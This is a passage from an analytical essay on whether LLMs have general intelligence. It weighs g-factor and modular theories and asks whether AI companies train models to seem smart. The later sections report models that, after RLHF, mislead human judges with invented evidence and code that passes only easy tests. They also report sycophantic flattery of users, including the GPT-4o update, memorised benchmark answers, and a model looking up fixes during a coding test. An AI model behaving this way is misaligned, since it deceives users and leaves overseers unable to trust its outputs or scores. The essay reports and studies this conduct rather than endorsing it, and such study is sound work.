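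The amount of training data makes it somewhat more plausible that LLMs are recombining text, because recombination needs a great deal of text and children show that general intelligence doesn't. But as a reader of Leiter Reports noted, LLMs can pick up new patterns from examples in a prompt. This is much closer to how a child learns, although the model doesn't retain what it learned after the conversation ends.

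Chen and colleagues answer people who think intelligence requires a body with two examples, the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and an imaginary alien who talks to us by radio. Hawking is a weak example because he had the full use of his body as a child. His case shows that someone can keep their intelligence without much movement, but not that they could acquire it that way. The alien is a better example, since few people would need to know about its body before calling it intelligent. But Daniel Story noticed a tension in the reply. Chen and colleagues call it anthropocentric to require control of a body, yet they define general intelligence as the ability to do almost everything that humans can do.

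LLMs also make things up. The article argues that people have false memories and biases too, and often state them with confidence. So errors alone don't rule out intelligence, but their pattern can still be informative. One reader of Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers might be unreliable, and claimed that an LLM's errors are completely unpredictable. If that were true, it would be a reason to suspect that the LLM's correct answers don't come from understanding either.

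In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe a 2025 experiment in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources. Their final classifications often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the LLMs tended to give confident verdicts even when the input flagged the uncertainty. The three conclude that matching answers can come from very different ways of judging.

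The experiment is some evidence against humanlike judgement in those models. But the difference showed up in the LLMs' behaviour, so it supports wider behavioural testing more than abandoning behavioural evidence. Training that rewards confident answers might produce the same pattern in a capable system. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also give the older example of pigeons that learned to pick out photographs of people, including photographs they had never seen. This didn't show that the pigeons could reason abstractly. But that example involves one skill, whereas the *Nature* argument rests on the number and variety of things that LLMs can do.

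### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of LLMs often accuse sceptics of the AI effect, and complain that they move the goalposts after each success.

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Giorgio Gilestro tries to separate fair scepticism from the kind that no evidence could change. Gilestro, a neurobiologist who studies insects, sees the second kind in research on animals too. When crows made hooked tools and used one tool to fetch another, scientists put it down first to instinct, then to conditioned reflex, then to a specialised adaptation, and accepted only decades later that crows reason about causes. Gilestro asks LLM sceptics to state in advance a test that would change their minds. Someone must be able to run the test, and it must count equally for a human or an animal.

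Changing the criterion for intelligence is sometimes justified. Many people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, they sensibly concluded that chess required less than they had thought. Benson-Tilsen thinks people forget to make this update, and Gilestro accepts that a single revision can be reasonable. But someone who has to revise repeatedly has learned that she is bad at telling which tasks require intelligence, which should make her less sure that LLMs lack it. The accusation that sceptics keep changing their criteria supports no stronger conclusion, because it concerns how they reason, and they may reason badly and still be right.

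Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite accusation, that enthusiasts have weakened the meaning of AGI. They say it originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and has come to mean high scores on standard tests. They cite the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Gilestro uses the same definition but views LLMs much more favourably, because he counts mathematics, code, conversation and fiction as different environments. He admits that a sceptic could count them all as a single environment, text.

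### Whether knowing how LLMs work defeats the inference

Vannacci (2026) objected in a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, that the argument treats both people and LLMs as black boxes when only the human mind is one. Nobody fully understands how brains produce thought, so intelligence is the best explanation for what people do. But engineers built LLMs and know their operating principle, statistical optimisation of next-token prediction. Vannacci thinks this already explains the output, and that to establish general intelligence, someone would have to show that the mechanism can't fully account for what the system does.

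No machine could meet that condition, because everything a machine does is produced by its mechanism. People might fail it too if neuroscientists one day traced every thought to the firing of neurons, but it would be absurd to conclude from this that nobody had ever been intelligent.

Also, knowing that developers trained a network to predict the next token does not settle whether it recalls answers or has learned a general procedure, as in Millière and Rathkopf's addition example. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version of the letter, Vannacci replies that a system can be complex without being mysterious. But Leon Bergen, the linguist among the article's four authors, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Part of Vannacci's objection still holds, and it is similar to Maudlin's. People know more about where an LLM's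 output comes from, and some of what they know favours memorisation or recombination. This makes general intelligence less probable without ruling it out.

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, offers an argument that would completely defeat the inference from impressive output to general intelligence if it worked. He first objects that defining intelligence as the ability to do "cognitive" tasks is circular if those are just the tasks that require intelligence. He also thinks the definition is too broad to separate intelligence from mimicry, just as "a yellowish metal" is too broad to separate gold from pyrite.

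But people could identify gold long before they knew any chemistry, by comparing it with samples everyone accepted and using tests that pyrite fails, such as weighing it. The *Nature* article appeals to clear cases in a similar way. Feser's comparison is still a useful warning about which tests to trust, because fluent conversation may be a weak test of intelligence, as yellow colour is of gold, and solving an unfamiliar problem may be a stronger one, as weight is.

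Feser's main argument compares AI to stage magic. However good David Copperfield's show is, nobody has to ask whether he is doing real magic, because sleight of hand can't produce it. Feser thinks computers can't produce real intelligence for a similar reason. They process symbols by their physical form and have no access to what the symbols mean, so in his view better output is just a better simulation. He therefore rejects comparing explanations for the output at all, and treats the matter as a conceptual point about how computers work.

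Feser's comparison with stage magic assumes what it needs to prove. Everyone agrees that sleight of hand can't saw a woman in half and put her back together, but people disagree about whether processing symbols can amount to reasoning. The results also differ, because a computer's correct proof is a real proof, while Copperfield never actually cut his assistant in two. A reader of Feser's blog asked whether, on his view, there is any particular behaviour that computers could never manage. If there isn't, his argument is about whether machines understand what they are doing, and it doesn't change the evidence about what they can do.

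The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question itself. It complains that the *Nature* article slides from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people use to mean superintelligence, although the article distinguishes the two. This makes the conclusion sound grander than it is, but doesn't affect the inference. The post also argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. This objection is more serious because it adds an explanation that the argument hasn't ruled out. An LLM could succeed at a very wide range of tasks because it has many of these abilities, and still lack others that anyone would take for granted in a person who could do the same work.

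## The case that intelligence has parts and language models have some of them

Wyeth's comment also contained the third position. He thought that intelligence isn't totally "atomic" but has various pieces, and that LLMs have some of them and lack others. He chose not to elaborate there and didn't name the pieces. Other people have developed this idea, and some have developed the opposite one.

On the atomic view, general intelligence is one thing, which a system has to some degree or lacks, so impressive performance on one task is good evidence that the system will do well on others. On the modular view, general intelligence consists of separable parts, and performance on one task is no evidence of the parts that task doesn't use.

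### Spearman's g

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single underlying ability, *g* (for general intelligence), explains why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Psychologists estimate *g* by finding the weighted average of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between people. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that *g* usually accounts for 40–60% of those differences. He adds that *g* predicts school results, job performance and health, and that estimates from very different sets of tests agree almost perfectly.

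So *g* is a solid statistic, but it may not correspond to anything in the mind. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, the weighted average of test scores, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that makes the scores rise and fall together. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, because an average can summarise scores without causing them, just as a consumer price index summarises thousands of prices without causing any of them.

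### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, put every possible agent on one scale. They turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

π is the agent and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An agent's intelligence is the sum of its expected success across all these environments, with simpler environments counting for more.

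Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. An environment with a 5-bit description has a weight of 1/32, and one with a 15-bit description has a weight of 1/32,768, so the same reward counts 1,024 times as much in the first. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns a lot of reward at chess but can't do anything else, and chess is only one fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

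They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on decision making in many environments but rejects this justification. The choice of weights matters for LLMs because it determines how much each weakness counts. A system that writes well but can't learn from last week's mistakes might score well under one set of weights and badly under another.

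Nobody can calculate the score exactly either. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is only asymptotically computable, meaning that a computer can approach the answer but never finish, which makes a practical test hard to build.

Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence gives a single number, but it doesn't require a single mechanism, so it could apply to a machine made of separate modules. They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and learning, and they don't specify which ones an agent needs. A decathlete also gets a single total, whatever mixture of running, jumping and throwing produced it.

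### An algorithm with a threshold

The central claim of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, by the AI alignment writer Thane Ruthenis, is that general intelligence is binary, so a mind either has it or doesn't. On this view, nearly all humans have it, and the brain's limited computing power holds them back. An AI that crossed the threshold would suddenly become much more capable.

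In the discussion under the post, Ruthenis described general intelligence as a planning algorithm that can use any new concept as soon as the mind has formed it. Suppose someone forgets noughts and crosses entirely and then hears the rules. Before playing a game, they can work out that the centre square is a good one to take. According to Ruthenis, an animal that finds a new fruit has to eat it to learn whether it is good. Ruthenis thought that LLMs were also below the threshold, and that their apparent communication was a set of reflexes.

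One commenter replied that general-purpose computers crossed the relevant threshold decades ago, and that no great leap followed even though programmers have since combined them with planning algorithms in many ways. The commenter thought humans outperform other animals because language and culture let them accumulate better concepts. Ruthenis answered that a mind has no use for language or culture unless it can already plan with new ideas. Another commenter agreed that universality is all or nothing, but expected a system to reach it once gradual improvements passed some level, as steadily heated water eventually boils.

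Comparing humans with animals can't show whether planning depends on accumulated concepts or a separate algorithm, because humans have both the culture and the supposed algorithm. LLMs are a better test, since they have absorbed a great deal of human culture. If accumulated concepts are what matters, LLMs should be able to plan with unfamiliar ideas. If planning takes a separate algorithm that they lack, they should plan badly with such ideas despite knowing a lot.

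### Theories with parts

Marvin Minsky argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind is a large collection of simple processes, none of which is intelligent by itself. Even building a tower of toy blocks takes one process to find a block, another to grasp it and another to put it in place. If one is missing, the tower won't get built, even if the rest work perfectly.

Psychologists have tried to list the parts of human intelligence. Legg and Hutter's survey includes Louis Thurstone's seven "primary mental abilities", such as verbal comprehension, spatial visualisation and reasoning. J. P. Guilford proposed 120 categories and later 150, which critics thought were too fine to measure.

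The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge in the middle, and *g* at the top. A modern version of the Stanford-Binet IQ test covers five broad areas: fluid reasoning, knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual-spatial processing and working memory. The hierarchy is a compromise between the atomic and modular views, because it allows for someone who is generally able and also has an especially good ear for music.

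A list of human abilities might be the wrong list for a machine. Remembering strings of digits and doing sums are hard enough for people to be worth including in an IQ test, but they are trivial for a computer. A machine could also lack an ability that no IQ test measures because everyone who takes the test has it, such as the ability to remember the next day that they took it.

### Language and thought

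Mahowald and colleagues defend in detail one division, between knowing a language and thinking with it. They cite brain scans in which a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or read computer code. They also cite people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, often after a stroke. Some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect.

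The paper uses this evidence against two fallacies: that anything good at language must be good at thinking, and that a model that reasons badly must be a bad model of language. LLMs of the time could correctly use sentences of the form "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". But when told that the syntax was better, they could have trouble concluding that the semantics was too.

The evidence from aphasia shows that thought can survive without much language, but not that an LLM could be fluent without being able to think. The brain scans make such an LLM more plausible, because they suggest that language and thought use different machinery. But as Mahowald and colleagues point out, people express so much of what they know in words that a model trained on text picks up many abilities that aren't really linguistic. A system that learns language this way may also learn some thinking.

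In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for the same division inside five LLMs. They chose five tasks about the form of language, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and five about using it, such as naming the capital of France. For each task they found a "circuit", a small set of the model's internal connections that could do the task almost as well as the whole model. If LLMs had a language network like the brain's, the circuits for the formal tasks should have overlapped heavily with one another and hardly at all with the circuits for the other five tasks.

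Two formal circuits overlapped only slightly more than a formal circuit and one of the others, with median overlaps of 0.15 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The division was clearer when Hanna and colleagues ran one task's circuit on another task, since formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on the rest. The models were small and could already do the tasks. Hanna and colleagues also note that some neuroscientists dispute the evidence for a separate language network in people.

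Still, a system can lack an ability even if no separate part of it is dedicated to that ability. Someone who never learned to swim, for example, isn't missing a body part. The modular view of LLMs requires that their behavior can show some abilities without others, which could happen even if the same connections served many purposes.

### Why correlated scores don't settle the matter

Intelligence could have separable parts even though people's scores on different tests consistently correlate. At least two theories predict these correlations without assuming a general ability.

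The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed the first, known as sampling theory, in 1916. Suppose the mind contains 100 small processes that vary independently from person to person, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 processes. If all the processes count equally, the correlation between the tests is the number they share divided by the number each one uses, or 25/50 = 0.5. All the tests then tend to correlate with each other, although they don't all share any one process.

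Han van der Maas and five colleagues proposed the second, called mutualism, in *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006). They showed that the correlations can arise because mental processes help one another during development. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading adds to her vocabulary. In a simplified version with two skills, each settles at its own starting value plus half the level of the other:

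vocabulary = a + ½ × reading

reading = b + ½ × vocabulary

Solving these gives a vocabulary of (4a + 2b)/3 and a reading level of (2a + 4b)/3. Each skill depends on both starting values, so the two skills have a correlation of 0.8 if a and b are unrelated and vary equally across children.

Mutualism may not be how human intelligence develops. It suggests that *g* should strengthen as children grow and their skills have time to reinforce one another. Gilles Gignac tested this in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), using data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. He found that *g* strengthened slightly up to about age 10, but much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests given at each age. The study had important limitations. But even if mutualism is wrong about children, it shows that test scores can correlate without a single cause.

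LLMs' scores on different tests correlate even more strongly than people's. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the differences between models, compared with 40–50% in human samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 LLMs and ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90%, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks.

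These results don't show that LLMs have more general intelligence than people. New models tend to beat old ones at everything, because developers design them to, and this alone makes scores correlate. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, his figure fell from 90% to 77%. Some of the remaining correlation may arise because developers train their models on much of the same text. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence, partly because their tests covered a narrower range than a full assessment of a person. According to Krakauer, they preferred "artificial general achievement", because LLMs seemed to have crystallised knowledge and showed little sign of fluid reasoning.

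Krakauer also looked for parts beneath the general factor. He subtracted it from the scores and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative. He took this as a sign that models trade some abilities for others, such as coding for knowledge.

But the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. Krakauer's five benchmarks had almost equal weight in the general factor, so removing it was nearly the same as removing each model's average. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. If the remainders were noise of equal size, their average correlation would be −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. He did find two pairs of benchmarks that stayed positively correlated, one for harder reasoning and one for routine arithmetic and code, but a standard statistical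 test didn't confirm a second factor.

A more basic reason why a general factor can't show that LLMs have every part of intelligence is that these methods analyse differences between systems, so they can't detect a part that every system lacks. Even if no LLM could remember what it learned last week, the general factor could still be as strong as any found so far. Similarly, nobody could discover that runners need hearts by comparing their race times, because they all have one. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) note in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that psychologists still mostly study general mechanisms and individual differences in separate fields.

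### A system with one weak part

Suppose an AI system has five parts, for recalling facts, writing clearly, calculating, planning, and learning from its mistakes. The first four each succeed 90% of the time, and the last only 10%. The system's average is 74%, which looks respectable.

A task that needs only the first two parts, such as writing a short encyclopedia entry, succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. A task that needs all five in sequence, such as running a project for a month, succeeds 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 6.6% of the time. An observer who sees only encyclopedia entries will be impressed. If she assumes the other three parts are equally good, she'll expect the project to succeed 59% of the time, nine times the actual rate.

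Improvements can mislead her as well:

| System | Average of the parts | Two-part task | Five-part task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74 | 81% | 6.6% |
| Four strong parts rise to 0.99 | 0.81 | 98% | 9.6% |
| Weak part rises to 0.5 | 0.82 | 81% | 33% |

In the second row, the encyclopedia entries become nearly perfect, but the system is still very bad at running projects. In the third, the entries don't improve, but the success rate on projects rises fivefold. Someone who judged progress by the entries would overestimate it in the second row and miss it in the third.

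The example assumes that the parts succeed or fail independently and that nothing can make up for a weak one, though in practice something often can. If the system could try the weak step ten times and recognise a success, that step would work 65% of the time, and the five-part task would succeed 43% of the time. A tool or a person could also supply the missing part. Krakauer compares testing LLMs without their tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down. That objection is fair for a test of usefulness. But if the user notices each mistake and explains how to avoid it, the project's success isn't evidence that the system can learn from its own mistakes.

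### What an impressive display would show

If *g* is a real capacity, an excellent legal brief written by an LLM is evidence about everything else the LLM might do, and the strength of that evidence depends on how closely performance on different tasks is correlated. If two tests have a correlation of 0.5 among people, someone who scores two standard deviations above average on one will, on average, score one above on the other. The correlations among LLMs support a narrower inference. A model that writes better briefs than other LLMs is probably also better than them at mathematics, but this doesn't show how it compares with a lawyer at either.

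One brief is almost no evidence of universal intelligence, because writing it is one complex task among infinitely many. Only success in many different environments would show a high score. Chen and colleagues argue similarly.

Ruthenis thought a single success could be decisive if only the general algorithm could have produced it. The LLM could then learn anything else, given enough computing power. But Ruthenis accepted that a weak general intelligence is very hard to tell apart from a very advanced store of learned skills, and either could produce a good brief.

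Under a modular theory, which gives the most cautious reading, the brief shows that the LLM has whatever parts of intelligence it used to write the brief. Fluent sentences are strong evidence that it knows the language, and a sound argument from an unusual precedent is some evidence that it can reason. Neither is much evidence that it could manage the case for a year. Even this reading requires knowing which parts the LLM used, which may not be the ones a lawyer would use.

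### Naming the missing part

The modular view can make it too easy to explain away results. When an LLM fails, its defenders can say it merely lacks a part, and when it succeeds, its critics can fall back on the "god of the gaps" reasoning that Demski complained about. A list as long as Guilford's will always include some part to blame. Atomic theories allow excuses too, since someone can blame any failure on a bad prompt and insist that the general ability is there. But a theory with no limit on the number of parts can fit any pattern of successes and failures, so the pattern isn't evidence for it.

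To avoid this, a modular theorist has to name the missing part and say which tasks need it before seeing the results. In the five-part example, the theorist can test the claim with tasks that each need four of the five parts. If the theorist has named the weak part correctly, the model will succeed at 66% of the tasks that leave out that part, but only 7% of the tasks that leave out any other part. If success rates were about the same whichever part was left out, the claim would be wrong.

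The theorist should also say whether training could supply the missing part. Mahowald and colleagues described a gap between language and reasoning in LLMs but didn't say it was permanent, and a year later Hanna and colleagues wrote that further training had markedly improved LLMs' reasoning. This improvement is consistent with the modular view, because a system can gain a part it used to lack, but it counts against the claim that LLMs could never learn to reason better. Wyeth didn't name a missing part, so no test result could count against the remark as it stands.

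## Whether AI companies train and test for looking intelligent

Wyeth gave no evidence for his premise that AI companies mainly optimise LLMs to seem smart. However, researchers have measured what some training methods reward, and companies have described a few of their own mistakes.

### How a wrong answer earns a reward

Preference training uses human approval as a stand-in for quality, but people approve some wrong answers. If an LLM is right half the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, they approve 65% of its answers overall. Training could raise this to 77.5% by making the LLM right three-quarters of the time, or by leaving it right half the time and making its wrong answers so convincing that raters approve 65% of them. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will tend towards whichever is easier to learn.

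*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in practice. The study compared each of two small LLMs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most common form of preference training.

The first LLM read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether it was right. The second LLM wrote short programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

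| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Votes on a public leaderboard | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two very easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The LLMs' accuracy barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions that the LLM got wrong both before and after training, so its wrong answers had become more persuasive. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't putting in less effort.

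Before training, the first LLM's invented evidence was sometimes nonsense, and the LLM sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it invented plausible statistics and argued consistently for one answer. The second LLM's programs became harder to read after training, so the students relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the program written after training passed only 27% of a thorough set of tests, compared with 58% for the one written before, but only the later program fooled the students.

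This is strong evidence that preference training can select for seeming correct, because the same LLM became more convincing without becoming more accurate. It is weaker evidence about current products, because the LLMs were small and are now old, the study covered only two tasks, and judges with much more than three minutes would have caught more errors.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a 2026 model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern using different measures. After preference training, an LLM received the evaluator's top rating for more than 80% of its responses, but it also used more misleading language, including vague "weasel words" on political questions.

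### Where flattery comes from

More recent research has mostly been about sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to flatter users and agree with them. In the capacity-plus-polish model, flattery is a kind of polish.

Researchers usually blame preference training for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small LLMs whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, the developers had used supervised fine-tuning, in which an LLM learns to imitate example answers. Each LLM took three sycophancy tests, and in all nine comparisons it was already at least 92% as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as it was after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

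Two of the LLMs then went through training on checkable results, and sycophancy rose in five of six comparisons. Most of the increases were small, but OLMo 3 had a large one on matters of opinion, where it took the user's side 82% of the time before this stage and more than 93% afterwards. This is surprising because automatic checks don't reward flattery, and the results don't show why it happened. They do suggest that training an LLM to get sums right doesn't stop it from flattering people.

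Sycophancy is also difficult to measure. One common method is to dispute an LLM's correct answer and see whether it gives in. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that the result depends on both how much the objection sways the LLM and how firmly it initially held its answer, and that later training mostly changes the latter.

If much of an LLM's sycophancy comes from human text, it could have arisen without anyone at the company wanting it. But developers choose the example answers, and a company that wanted to please users could choose pleasing ones. The study therefore casts more doubt on the usual account of how companies select for appearance than on the claim that they do.

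Human raters also like agreement less than the usual account suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied three collections of human preferences. In votes from the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20% of the time, and the rest were ties. Some of this preference was reasonable, because the user was right. But when users made moral or interpersonal claims that an AI grader judged invalid, the gap grew from 9 points to 23. In another collection, built from raters in five countries, people preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims slightly more often. Whether preference training rewards flattery therefore depends a lot on whose preferences the company uses.

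### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

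OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

This is the clearest case of a company putting users' approval ahead of its own experts' doubts, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent it. But OpenAI also describes using a mix of rewards, including for answers that are correct, helpful and safe as well as for answers users like. It reversed the update within days because the flattery was so obvious, and might have kept a model that flattered users only slightly.

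### A leaderboard built on votes

Companies can also select for looking intelligent after training, when they choose which version of a model to release. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings, and companies advertise high rankings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies had tested many private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4.

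Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. With that much noise, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

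In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed how much this matters. It said the paper's simulated gain of 100 points depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. (The paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.) LMArena put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. A lead of 11 points means winning about 52% of the votes. LMArena added that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it would mark some scores as provisional until enough new votes came in.

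LMArena is probably right that luck adds little once a model has enough votes. But new votes can't correct the score of a version that won because voters liked its tone, since the new voters will like it too. According to the AI news site The Decoder, LMArena said that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". That may well be good for users, but it also selects models for what people like, which is close to what Wyeth described.

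In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on a popular leaderboard for AI models, and users were confused because it didn't seem that good to them. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats a likely explanation, that the version on the leaderboard was "optimized for conversationality" and wasn't the one the public could use.

Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from similar requests, but had limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result isn't evidence about human votes, because an LLM judges that test. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so the paper's criticisms warrant some caution.

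The sceptical paper *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that leaderboards like this measure how persuasive a model's output is to typical users with typical requests. That goes a bit too far, because voters often prefer an answer for being right, but a vote doesn't show whether the voter chose an answer because it was right or because it was persuasive.

### Benchmark scores

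A benchmark score also affects how intelligent a model looks. The score doesn't depend on readers' taste, but people who never see the model's work still judge the model by it.

SWE-bench Verified was for a while the main test of AI models' programming ability. It has 500 tasks taken from real problems in open-source software. The model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests then check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported two faults in the benchmark.

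The first fault was in the tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI had picked these tasks because they looked suspicious, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other tasks were sound, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the total, were seriously flawed.

Many of these flaws make models look worse than they are. In one task, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description. A programmer who fixed the problem correctly but gave the function another name would fail. In another task, the description covers only one of the three bugs that the tests check for.

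The second fault was contamination. OpenAI used its model GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that each could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's reference number, produced the exact correction and its line numbers. These are the most striking examples, and they don't show how many points memorization added to any score.

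If a test requires a detail that nobody could work out from the task description, passing it suggests that the model has seen the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced the setting that the hidden tests required.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit that relied mostly on AI agents found that 27.4% of the tasks were broken, and an audit by software engineers found that 34.1% were. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail, but an independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*,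 found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, only 65.9% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. The engineers found that 9.4% of the tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Luck or a copied answer could account for other passes.

Some models do copy solutions on coding tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' histories. According to a company blog, Hyrax (2026), a study by the coding company Cursor found that 63% of the successes of one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 came from looking up the fix. When Cursor blocked this, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

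These figures are second-hand, and Cursor sells a model of its own. But if they are right, the copying hid a good deal of real ability. The model looked up the fix on about 55% of all tasks, and its score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't do so, so it could probably have solved around three-quarters of those tasks without looking.

### Rewarding work that passes a check

The best argument against Wyeth's premise is that companies now train LLMs on many tasks whose results a computer can check, where polish doesn't increase the reward. An LLM trained this way can still learn to produce impressive work, but only because correct work is often impressive.

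Wen and colleagues also used the same training method to reward LLMs for correctness itself. Accuracy improved, and the LLMs' wrong answers misled the judges far less often. This suggests that the earlier results came from rewarding an imperfect measure of correctness rather than from reinforcement learning as such.

Customers provide a second check. A company might buy a subscription to a coding assistant after a good demonstration, but it will renew only if the assistant keeps doing useful work. If the company uses the assistant to move its payroll to new software and employees aren't paid on time, the assistant's charm won't make up for the failure. An AI company that depends on renewals therefore has a strong reason to care about its product's capacity to do the work.

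That reason is stronger the sooner customers discover a failure. They notice a payroll error within days. A firm may take years to learn that a market forecast was wrong, and even then it may blame the market. A patient may never find out that a reassuring explanation of her symptoms was mistaken. When failures are this hard to detect, customers pay for what seems good, much as raters approve it.

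### Exploiting the check

An automatic check can also be a poor measure, because it covers only what its author thought to include. In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the LLM for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose that reward to imitate a hurried human judge, and the LLM learned to write faulty programs that passed easy tests, including ones it had never seen.

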